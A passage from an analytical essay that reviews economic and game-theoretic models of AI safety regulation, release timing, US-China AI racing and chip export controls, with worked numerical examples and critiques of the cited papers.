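*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar supply chain and finds no backfiring. One provider supplies a model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but do not directly cost the provider anything.

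Each firm trains until another example would cost more than the accidents it would prevent, and it reaches the same total however much the provider has done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this total is 100 and the provider contributes 30, so the firm adds 70. A rule requiring a total of 90 changes nothing, while one requiring 120 makes the firm add 90 and leaves the provider's contribution at 30. In other cases the provider does more under a stricter rule, but it never does less.

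Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model having quadratic costs and no competition or explicit bargaining process. The payment terms alone are enough to explain it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer receives a share of revenue before the specialist's costs are deducted. In Tsoy's, the fee depends on what a firm gains from the AI model after paying for its own safety work, so a provider that leaves more of that work to its customers can charge them less.

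If this assumption alone changes in the basic example of Laufer and colleagues, backfiring disappears. Suppose the developer receives half of what remains after the specialist's costs. With no rule, the developer adds 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.5, for total safety of 0.75. If a rule required 0.7 and the developer contributed nothing, the specialist would spend 0.7² = 0.49 to earn 0.7, leaving 0.21 to divide. The developer would get 0.105, compared with 0.1875 if it contributed 0.25 as before. No other requirement below 0.75 would give the developer a reason to contribute less either, because a requirement can never increase what is left after the specialist's costs.

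In Tsoy's model, the firms also make up any shortfall from their preferred total of safety work, so a requirement below that total has no effect. This keeps a low requirement from backfiring only when the firms do some of the safety work. If the provider did all of it and received a share of revenue before the firms' costs were deducted, a requirement slightly below the current level could lead the provider to stop and leave the firms to meet the lower standard.

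To predict the effect of a rule on specialists, a forecaster needs to know the terms on which developers sell access to their models. These contracts are easier to observe than a company's attitude to risk, but the rule can change them, because a specialist that faces it has good reason to ask the developer to share the cost or guarantee a minimum level of safety. A forecast that assumes the contract stays the same would repeat the mistake Lucas described.

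Tsoy's conclusion holds only while everyone stays in the market. A very strict rule could lead the firms to stop using the AI model, or the provider to withdraw it. Tsoy's analysis also assumes perfect enforcement and covers ordinary failures, such as toxic output or bad legal advice, rather than catastrophes.

Even without a rule, competition generally leads firms in Tsoy's model to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because it pays for all of its safety work but gets only part of the resulting gain through negotiation. A subsidy to the provider could correct this.

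### Releasing too early or too late

In Choi and colleagues' model of release timing, two firms each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it for one period before deciding. Release reveals whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for some of the harm. Testing is less disruptive but may miss a fault. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

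Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 55% chance that the systems are unsafe. They rest on the same technology, so either both are safe or neither is. A safe system earns 1 per period and an unsafe one costs 1 in liability, and the firms split these amounts if both release. Tests catch every fault, and a firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market. One firm's expected earnings over the two periods are then:

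| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 0.175 | 0.26 |
| **Wait** | 0.09 | 0.225 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and each earns 0.175, although each would earn 0.225 if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the first firm's advantage grows and as the two systems' faults become more closely related. When faults are more closely related, two safe systems more often compete in the second period, when a head start is valuable.

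Higher liability could stop this race, but its effect is hard to predict over part of the range. If liability for an unsafe release were above about 1.31, each firm would prefer to wait whatever its rival did. Between about 1.06 and 1.31, both releasing and both waiting are equilibria, because a firm wants to wait only if it expects its rival to wait. If a regulator raised liability from 1 to 1.2, both firms might wait, but they might also both still release.

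Imperfect testing can reverse the case for a ban on early release. If tests caught only 75% of unsafe systems and liability stayed at 1, each firm would earn 0.175 by releasing now but only about 0.105 by waiting. A ban would raise the firms' profits if tests were perfect, but here it would lower them, because firms learn something from early release that they may not learn from testing.

Firms can also wait too long. Suppose the systems have a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests still catch 75% of faults, and the first firm to release keeps only 55% of the market. Each firm earns 0.10 if both release now and about 0.07 if both wait. If only one releases, it earns 0.02, while the other earns 0.18 because it learns from its rival's experience without taking the risk. Each firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn less than if both had released.

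This is too little entry for the firms, but it may be better for the public. In the same example, early release is better for society only if the harm from an unsafe system is less than about 1.2 times a safe one's total benefit in a single period. More generally, Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither firm releases early.

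They recommend that a firm should bear the same fraction of the harm as it captures of the benefit. If half the benefit of a safe system goes to consumers, for example, the firm should be liable for half the harm. This aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm may still want to be first, so they also suggest policies that reduce the advantage of being first, such as support for models that anyone can download. They say that if such policies are not enough, direct rules on release may be justified.

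Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that a mandatory waiting period before release would make AI systems worse. In Qi's model, a firm improves its system until it declares the system ready, then must freeze it during a review of fixed length. Qi concludes that firms would declare their systems ready earlier by the length of the review, and so release less developed versions on the same date as they would have without the rule.

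But this conclusion does not follow from the model's formula. A firm's payoff is the value of its system times its market share, discounted for the time until release. A review of length Δ multiplies that payoff by exp(−rΔ), where r is the discount rate, whichever completion date the firm chooses, so the best date does not change. Firms would finish their systems when they would have without the review, and the public would get the same systems later.

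A delay could still lower quality under other assumptions. Suppose a foreign competitor is exempt from the rule and will release its system in week 40. A domestic firm facing a ten-week review must freeze its system by week 30 to avoid coming second, so it may give up ten weeks of development. The forecast then depends on whether the rule covers every serious rival and, as Qi notes, on whether firms can keep improving their systems during the review.

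### When developers copy what succeeds

The firms in these models work out the consequences of each choice before they act. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers imitate whoever is doing well. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, comes from the study of how traits spread through animal populations.

Han and colleagues model 100 simulated developers that race in pairs. Each developer always takes safety precautions, never takes them, or starts carefully and then copies its rival's previous move. A developer sometimes compares its earnings with another's, and the further it is behind, the more likely it is to switch to the other's approach. Developers also occasionally try a new approach at random. The researchers calculate how common each approach becomes in the long run.

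In the main example, careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their earnings. Developers share an income of 4 at each step of the race, and there is a final prize of 10,000. The prize matters far more than the income in a race of 100 steps, where it is worth 100 per step, but far less in a race of a million steps, where it is worth 0.01 per step.

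For a short race, it is enough to look at the prize. Count the prize as 1, and multiply a careless developer's winnings by 1.5, because it gets them in two-thirds of the time. If p is the chance of disaster, a developer can expect:

| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Careless** | 1.5(1 − p) | 0.75(1 − p) |

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if 0.5 > 0.75(1 − p), which means p is above 33%. But an approach tends to spread by imitation if it earns more on average against an even mix of both types, and caution does so only if 0.5 > 2.25(1 − p), which means p is above 78%.

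Between 33% and 78%, a safety rule would therefore help developers, because they become careless even though they would all earn more by being careful. Above 78%, developers become careful without a rule. Below 33%, a rule would lower their earnings, because they gain more from speed than they lose from disasters.

If the risk is 70%, two firms that choose best responses could end up either both careful or both careless, since both outcomes are equilibria. Developers in the evolutionary model, who imitate each other, tend to end up careless.

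In a long race, regulation can reduce welfare by making developers too cautious. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% and inspectors catch careless work half the time, in which case the developer loses its income for that step. Two careless developers earn about 1.35 each per step, compared with 1 each for two careful ones. But when a careful developer competes with a careless one, the careful one earns 1.8 and the careless one 1.08, because the careful developer takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught. Developers therefore tend to become careful, although they would all earn more if they were all careless. Han and colleagues conclude that looser monitoring would improve welfare in such cases.

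That conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure the developers' average payoff, excluding harm to outsiders. Suppose each disaster in the short race also did outsiders harm equal to the value of the prize. Carelessness would then be worse overall at any risk above 11%, instead of 33%. A government that cared about the public would want to regulate many races that are classified as better left alone under this model.

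Having more teams also strengthens the case for a rule in a short race. It raises the chance that at least one team is careless and wins, so caution no longer spreads without a rule, even when the risk is high.

Imitation may reasonably describe how many smaller companies adopt safety practices. It is less convincing for a few leading developers, which can study each other closely and anticipate how a rival would respond to a rule.

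The forecasts from all five models can change when a single assumption does:

| Model | Assumed goal | Policy | Predicted response | Change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Share of revenue minus own costs | Safety minimum for specialists, just below the current level | Developer stops contributing and safety falls | Developer's pay depends on what remains after the specialist's costs |
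| Tsoy | Profit, with fees that reflect firms' safety costs | Safety minimum for firms using the model | Safety stays the same or rises | Provider does all the safety work and takes a share of revenue before firms' costs |
| Choi and colleagues | Profit over two periods, minus liability | Ban on early release when tests are reliable | Both firms wait and earn more | Tests miss enough faults that the ban lowers profits |
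| Qi, corrected | Discounted value of market share | Fixed review period with the system frozen | Same quality, released later | An exempt rival has a fixed release date, so firms freeze their systems earlier |
| Han and colleagues | None; developers copy higher earners | Safety rule in a short race with moderate risk | Developers become careful and earn more | The race is long and the risk low, so enforced caution lowers earnings |

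## Models of governments racing for advanced AI

No authority can bind both the United States and China the way a regulator can bind every company in its jurisdiction. Models of the competition between them therefore use the structure of a race again, now treating each country as a single actor. Analysts disagree about which game the two countries are playing, and whether a treaty could slow them down depends largely on which game it is.

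### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a deliberately simple model built for RAND, a US research organisation. Two identical countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI.

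The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, its gain from using AGI once the technology exists. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

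A country whose rival keeps to the baseline can raise its expected prize by accelerating. The gain is

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this gain is more than c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the gain, there are two equilibria: both countries keep to the baseline, or both accelerate. Both prefer the slower outcome, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to. This is a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a rabbit alone.

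In this model, both countries can accelerate whatever the value of c. Once one country accelerates, the other faces the same cost whether or not it accelerates too, so the cost doesn't affect its decision. The same was true in the race between firms when a firm's own conduct had no effect on the risk.

### How one number changes the game

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. First place is worth 10 and second place 4, and a country that accelerates alone wins with probability 0.8. It departs from RAND's model in one respect: both countries lose C only if the winner accelerated, so a cautious country can prevent the danger by winning. A country's expected payoffs are then:

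| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 7 | 5.2 − 0.8C |
| **Accelerate** | 8.8 − 0.8C | 7 − C |

A country gains from accelerating only if C is below 2.25 when its rival is cautious, or below 9 when its rival accelerates. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 2.25 and a stag hunt when C is between 2.25 and 9. When C is above 9, neither country accelerates, even if it expects the other to. Under RAND's assumption about risk, with the same prizes and odds, the first boundary would be 1.8 and there would be no second boundary.

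In the stag hunt, C also affects how much the countries need to trust each other. When C is 3, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to do the same. When C is 5, 27% is enough.

These results assume that both countries see the danger the same way. Suppose instead that Washington puts C at 1, Beijing puts it at 5, and each knows the other's view. Washington accelerates whatever Beijing does. Beijing would match restraint by Washington, but it expects Washington to accelerate, so it accelerates too.

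Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limits of their model. They also note that second place could be better than first if latecomers learn from the leader, and that a fast country might have an accident that turns its public against AI. The danger could be greater if both countries accelerate than if only one does. The United States may care more about building the most advanced systems, while China may care more about spreading their use. In the model, governments set the pace of development, although private companies build the leading American systems.

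### Racing over many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which AGI may arrive in each round. Until it does, the countries earn returns on the AI they already have.

Suppose first that each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. With the prizes above, RAND's version of the risk and a c of 1, accelerating against a cautious rival brings a net gain of 0.8 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is an equilibrium only if the baseline pace earns at least 0.09 more per round before then than accelerating alone. But a country that accelerates may well earn more during those rounds, because it has better products to sell. In that case, playing over many rounds makes restraint harder to sustain.

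Restraint is much easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Suppose that both keep to the baseline unless one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently, and that interim returns are the same at either pace. Restraint now holds whenever c is above 0.18, compared with 1.8 in the single-round game, because a country that accelerates first gets a head start of only one round, and AGI will probably not arrive in that time. If the rival took five rounds to notice, c would have to be above 0.74. Verification helps in this model by shortening the head start.

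### The argument over payoffs

Supporters of racing usually begin with how much the winner would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage. He added that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which examines this argument critically, connects it to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski's idea that a preponderance of power prevents war, because the stronger side does not need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to.

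The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports Aschenbrenner's point about safety, since a leader in it can be more cautious the further ahead it is. But that requires a large lead, and trying to gain one may cause the rival to speed up as well.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the payoffs that they think supporters of racing have in mind and revise them in three steps:

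| | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes. A more dangerous race is therefore still a prisoner's dilemma until racing while the other government holds back is worth no more than mutual restraint. The benefits of cooperation then make the game a stag hunt.

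Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer several reasons to think winning the race would bring less power than expected. A country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rivals. Those rivals could steal its models, copy their abilities through a public interface or sabotage its data centres. If AI improved itself very quickly, the winning country might lose control of it.

Their last step is less well justified. They raise the value assigned to mutual restraint because cooperation could improve safety and reduce the risk of war. But some of those benefits would require a working agreement, and the game is supposed to predict whether the countries would reach one.

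In every row of the table, racing is still the better response to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. They also note that human extinction might be far worse than domination by a rival. If that made both countries racing a worse outcome for each than holding back alone, the game in the last row would no longer be a stag hunt, and each country would hold back whatever the other did.

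*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2024 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the belief that motivates a race to superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. If governments believe that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, a country that seems close to building it gives its rival a reason to attack.

The case against the prisoner's dilemma becomes clearer if restraint means that nobody builds AGI. Suppose both countries then get 0, a country that builds it safely gains W, and a catastrophe costs each country D. If q is the chance of catastrophe, a country with a cautious rival prefers to hold back when

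q > W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to deter a country from racing when it is sure its rival has stopped. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold. It matters when the country is unsure about its rival, because a country with a greater fear of losing needs more confidence that the other has stopped.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, conclude that countries developing AI face a stag hunt. They reason that a developer can shut others out of its models, but one country's use of a model does not use it up, so both countries stand to gain from working together, through trade and by preventing dangerous mistakes. This describes commercial uses reasonably well, but a military advantage exists only in relation to a rival. They give no payoffs, so their argument cannot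 show whether the shared gains outweigh that advantage.

### Racing despite an acknowledged catastrophe

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His model uses real options theory, which treats a delayed investment as an option the investor can use later. Waiting is usually valuable when an investment is uncertain and irreversible. Tan asks what happens to that value when a rival might move first and a failure would harm everyone.

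The first country to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the country gains its full value, V, while the other country gets nothing. Otherwise both lose D. The payoffs are

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe cancels out again, so going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two levels the "suicide region", in which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

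Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 100. The region then runs from V = 1.25 to V = 26.25. If V is 10, the first country to deploy expects a payoff of −13 and the other expects −20. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower boundary at 1.25 but moves the upper one to 251.25, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

However, the comparison between −13 and −20 leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys, which would be worth 0 to both. A country that expected its rival to wait would wait too. If that possibility is included, the same numbers describe a stag hunt, and Tan's result is its worse equilibrium. Tan responds that RAND's model covers the choice to enter a race, while his covers a race already under way, in which each country assumes the other is accelerating.

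Another argument supports that assumption. If both countries expect V to pass 26.25, where deployment is worthwhile in itself, each wants to deploy slightly before the other, so the planned date moves earlier and earlier until neither waits. But a larger D postpones the point at which deployment is worthwhile. If the countries never expect to reach that point, they have no initial date to move ahead of, so the size of the catastrophe still matters. Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for later work.

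Tan also considers a country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × D. If D is 100, it would rather deploy first than second even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

### Predictions for treaties and pauses

Each account implies a different response to policy. The first three rows of the table use the example with prizes of 10 and 4:

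| | Treaty to keep to the baseline | Verification | Unilateral pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma (C = 1)** | Each country gains 1 by breaking it, so it needs a larger penalty | Helps only if a penalty or retaliation follows | Rival keeps accelerating, and the pausing country falls from 6 to 4.4 |
| **Stag hunt (C = 5)** | Holds if each expects the other to comply | Can be enough on its own | Rival follows if it sees and believes the pause; otherwise the pausing country falls from 2 to 1.2 |
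| **Restraint dominates (C = 12)** | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Rival holds back anyway |
| **Tan's model** | A voluntary pause fails | Calms the early race but may set off a sprint near the end | Rival takes the prize, and the risk remains |

Tan expects verification to have opposite effects at different times. A leader that knows its rival is years from deployment can put safety first. But a country that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

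Tan therefore recommends changing the payoffs. If countries shared the prize, they would lose less by coming second. In the numerical example, the first country would wait as long as is best for both together only if the second received about 49% of V. Alternatively, a country could put up collateral that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Full deterrence would require collateral of 2D, which Tan accepts no country could afford when D is the loss from global ruin. A smaller amount would still raise the threshold for deployment, but the United States and China would first have to agree on who would hold it.

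Unlike models in which countries start level, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers a leader and a laggard that must decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the model combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. The laggard might deploy the risky technology while still behind only if it is capable and the rivals are highly hostile. Forecasting how countries would respond to a treaty therefore requires estimating the gap between them as well as the danger.

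The gap between the leader and the laggard also affects what they could trade. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing, because each side would lose by leaving it. But when the rewards of leadership are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

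### Evidence for the payoffs

None of these authors measured what the US or Chinese government wants. Their evidence comes from what the two governments have said and done. Abraham and colleagues represent payoffs with letters and don't assign them values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose numbers to show the order in which outcomes are preferred. Tan places the current race inside the suicide region on a diagram without estimating V, π or D.

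The evidence on whether the United States is racing to win is mixed. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent attempt to win.

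Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. Public statements are weak evidence, however, about a programme that a government would have reason to hide. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. If Washington believes an exaggerated version of that story, the belief could be dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite earlier work by Stafford and colleagues in which a country that overestimates its rival's capability may invest too much in its own, raising the risk.

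In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the best response to a racing rival is to race, so neither game can explain a situation in which the United States races and China does not. In that situation, the Chinese government might think the danger is great enough to justify holding back alone. It might also doubt that AGI is close, lack the chips to go faster, or care more about putting AI to use than about reaching AGI first. Each explanation implies a different Chinese response to an American pause.

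Tan points out that the race accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe, as his model predicts. But governments would also behave this way in a prisoner's dilemma, in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, or if they did not believe the warnings. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make the expected harm from catastrophe small in their calculations, however large it really was.

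A serious but survivable AI accident would be a better test. If it raised both governments' estimates of C from 1 to 5, the example with prizes of 10 and 4 would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and a verified treaty that would have failed before could hold. Tan predicts that such an accident would slow the race only if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize, and would speed it up if each country trusted its own safety work more than its rival's.

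## Trade models of chip export controls

The race models leave out trade between the United States and China. When an American company sells an advanced chip to China, the sale may strengthen a rival country, but it also earns the company money that it can spend on designing the next chip. Trade models can weigh these effects against each other. The best policy in these models depends heavily on whether the US government wants only to raise American income or also wants to hold China back.

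### Competing for profits

Strategic trade theory is about how a government can use trade policy to shift profits from foreign companies to its own. In 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer analysed two companies from different countries that sell the same product in a third country. Each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Brander and Spencer showed that a government can raise its country's income by subsidising its company's exports. The subsidy commits the company to producing more, and the rival's best response is to produce less.

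Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American and a Japanese company sell in Europe, where the price is 130 minus their total output. Each unit costs 10 to make. Without subsidies, each company makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If the US government pays its company 30 per unit, the American company makes 60 units and the Japanese one cuts its output to 30. After subtracting the subsidy, the United States earns 1,800 and Japan earns 900. If Japan also subsidises its company, and each government chooses its best subsidy given the other's, both pay 24 per unit and each country earns only 1,152, so the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

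In 1986 Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed that the best policy can reverse if companies compete by setting prices. An export tax leads the American company to raise its price, which lets its Japanese rival charge more too. Suppose each company's sales equal 40 units plus its rival's markup minus its own. Without a tax, both choose a markup of 40 and each earns 1,600. A US tax of 30 per unit raises the American markup to 60 and the Japanese one to 50. The United States again earns 1,800, counting the tax revenue, but Japan earns 2,500.

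If the US government misjudged how the companies compete and used a tax of 30 in the first example or a subsidy of 30 in the second, US income would fall to 1,000. Chip manufacturing is probably closer to the first example. Miao (2024) points out in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* that when companies have to build capacity before they sell anything, competing on price leads to the same result as competing on quantity.

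In both examples the government wants its company to keep exporting, so neither can explain a ban. To explain one, a model must include a harm from the sale itself, such as knowledge reaching a rival.

### How knowledge travels with goods

In *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025) built a model in which selling goods abroad also spreads the knowledge behind them. The model covers 17 large economies (counting the European Union as one) and the rest of the world, each divided into 23 sectors.

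In the model, a sector becomes more productive as it gains ideas, some from its own researchers and some from research elsewhere. The knowledge that a Chinese sector receives from an American one is proportional to

(share of its purchases that come from the American sector)^ν × (ideas the American sector produces)

The exponent ν (nu) is the diffusion elasticity, which measures how strongly the flow of knowledge depends on trade. Halving the American share of a Chinese sector's purchases cuts the knowledge the sector receives from American research by about 19% if ν is 0.3 and by about 29% if ν is 0.5.

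Market size determines how much research takes place. People go into research as long as the expected profits cover their wages, so in the long run each sector spends a fixed share of its sales on research. An export control has three effects. It reduces the flow of American knowledge to China. It reduces American sales, and therefore American research. It also reduces the American competition that Chinese producers face at home, so they sell more and have a reason to do more research.

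In a simplified version with two identical countries, a small export tax lowers the level of technology in both, because the extra research in the targeted country doesn't make up for the lost knowledge. If knowledge did not travel with goods, the same tax would make the targeted country more advanced. The prediction that controls set China back therefore depends on ν.

To estimate ν, Ma and colleagues measured knowledge flows with patent citations, which record the earlier inventions that a new one builds on. They compared citations with trade across countries and industries. Because a country that learns quickly may trade more as a result, they looked for changes in trade that had other causes. In one approach, they predicted a country's exports to a market from the growth of other countries' exports to the same market. In another, they used improvements in air transport, which helped some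 pairs of countries and some industries more than others.

Both approaches gave estimates of about 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the statistical method, and the main simulations use 0.307. The estimates fall to 0.2–0.3 when Ma and colleagues separate citations within industries from citations between them.

### What the model predicts for export controls

Ma and colleagues represented US controls as a 30% tax on exports to China in six sectors that make goods with both civilian and military uses. Starting from the world economy of 2015 to 2019, they calculated that the controls would lower real income by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States. Raising the tax to 100% would increase China's loss to 0.82% and leave the American loss about the same, at 0.05%. South Korea and Taiwan would gain slightly.

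Almost all of China's loss comes from slower technological progress. With technology held fixed, its income would fall by only 0.03%. The response of research reduces the loss only slightly, since the loss would be 0.42% if research could not respond.

Ma and colleagues conclude that controls stimulate research in China's dual-use sectors, but the effect is uneven. Chinese research rises by 7.2% in the sector that includes aircraft and ships, but falls by 1.2% in computers and electronics, which includes chips. This is probably because Chinese electronics makers lose so much American knowledge that they become less competitive in other markets, and lose more sales there than they gain at home. Their technology falls by 2.2%, though this figure is sensitive to ν. When Ma and colleagues estimated ν separately for each sector, they got 0.20 for computers and electronics, and the fall shrank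 to 1.5%.

The 30% figure is an assumption about how strict the controls are. Unlike a ban or a refused licence, a tax brings in revenue, so the simulation may understate the American loss. The simulation's sectors are also far broader than AI chips. The model treats a chip as an ordinary input and a source of knowledge but has no measure of AI capability, so it cannot be used to estimate how far a chip shortage would set back a Chinese AI developer.

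Controls might also change ν. The estimate comes from decades of mostly ordinary trade, when buying foreign goods was an easy way to learn from them. If China responded to controls by recruiting foreign engineers or stealing designs, its knowledge would depend less on what it bought. The Lucas critique would then apply to the structural model too.

The model has some indirect support. When Ma and colleagues simulated the fall in trade barriers between 1996 and 2007, the Chinese sectors facing the most import competition did less research but advanced faster, which matches what other economists have found in data from the period. A revised version of the paper, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026), again finds that US controls slow technological progress in both countries.

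### The best policy depends on the goal

Ma and colleagues also calculated which taxes and subsidies on trade with China would be best for the United States. The answer changes with the government's objective and with the other policies available to it:

| What the US maximises | Policies available | Exports of computers and electronics to China | US income | China's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
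| Its own income | Trade taxes and subsidies | 65.4% subsidy | +3.95% | +6.49% |
| Its own income, if research cannot change | Trade taxes and subsidies | 10.4% subsidy | +0.35% | −0.12% |
| Its own income | Trade policy and production subsidies | 0.1% subsidy | +11.58% | +6.97% |
| Its own income minus a tenth of China's | Trade taxes and subsidies | 500% tax | +1.43% | −1.05% |

A government that cares only about American income would subsidize electronics exports to China. The larger market would lead American companies to do nearly five times as much research, and productivity in the sector would double. China would gain even more than the United States, because it would get cheaper goods and the knowledge that comes with them. The same policy would also put a 166% tariff on Chinese electronics entering the United States, so it is not free trade.

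The export subsidy is mainly an indirect way to pay for research. If the government can subsidise production at home, it has almost no reason to subsidise electronics exports, and American income rises by much more.

Gains this large should be treated with caution. Ma and colleagues assume that doubling the number of researchers in a sector produces about 87% more ideas, a value they chose to fit other features of their model. The estimates they cite from other studies imply only about 41% to 52% more. They tested a lower value by simulating China's earlier trade liberalisation, but that was a much smaller change than a fivefold increase in research.

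In the last row of the table, China's income has a welfare weight of −0.1. A government with this weight would give up 0.1% of its own income to lower China's by 1%. The recommended tax on electronics exports rises to 500%, the highest the calculation allows, to stop knowledge from reaching China. Some other exports still receive subsidies, including 39% for pharmaceuticals and 20% for machinery.

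However, the published figures do not support the claim that this policy is best at a weight of −0.1. By that standard, the export subsidies in the first row score

3.95 − 0.1 × 6.49 = 3.30

while the prohibitive taxes score

1.43 + 0.1 × 1.05 = 1.54

Even a government that wanted China to be poorer would therefore choose the subsidies over the prohibitive taxes, unless the weight were more negative than about −0.33, meaning that it would give up 1% of its own income to lower China's by 3%. The computer search may have stopped at a policy that no small change could improve and missed a better, very different one.

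A government hostile enough toward China could still plausibly switch from subsidies to prohibitive taxes. But the switch must come at a much higher level of hostility than Ma and colleagues assumed, and their results do not show the exact level. To predict US chip policy with this model, a forecaster would need to know fairly precisely how much weight the government gives to this hostility. The 2026 revision considers a range of geopolitical concerns and describes a trade-off between limiting the spread of technology to China and sustaining American research.

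These calculations also assume that China does not retaliate. If it restricted its own exports in response to a prohibitive tax, the United States might lose income instead of gaining 1.43%.

Other goals can change the best policy too. In *Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment*, large countries also value the political allegiance of smaller ones, so their best tariff is higher than the one that would maximise their income.

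Even a government that is not hostile to a rival may want to restrict the rival's technology. The University of Texas at Austin paper *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China* (2025) describes a model in which limiting American companies' joint ventures in China from 1999 would have raised US welfare and innovation. A company that shares technology with a Chinese partner gets part of the venture's profits, while other American companies face stronger Chinese competitors. The company may therefore share more technology than is good for the United States as a whole.

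*Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) also finds that a country can raise its own income by influencing which technologies a rival develops. One way is to commit to future trade policies, because companies choose what to research based on the markets they expect. This works only if companies believe the commitment. The United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since 2022, so Chinese companies have reason to doubt any announcement about the next ten years.

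### Chip factories and the risk of disruption

Miao models a narrower industry, chip foundries, in more detail. Foundries manufacture chips to other companies' designs. The model includes five foundries, including TSMC of Taiwan (the market leader), Samsung of South Korea and SMIC of mainland China.

Each quarter, the model picks one foundry at random, and that foundry decides how much effort to put into developing its next generation of technology. All the foundries then decide how much capacity to build in the United States, mainland China and the rest of the world. Finally, either trade continues or a disruption cuts the three markets off from each other, in which case a factory can sell only in the market where it is located.

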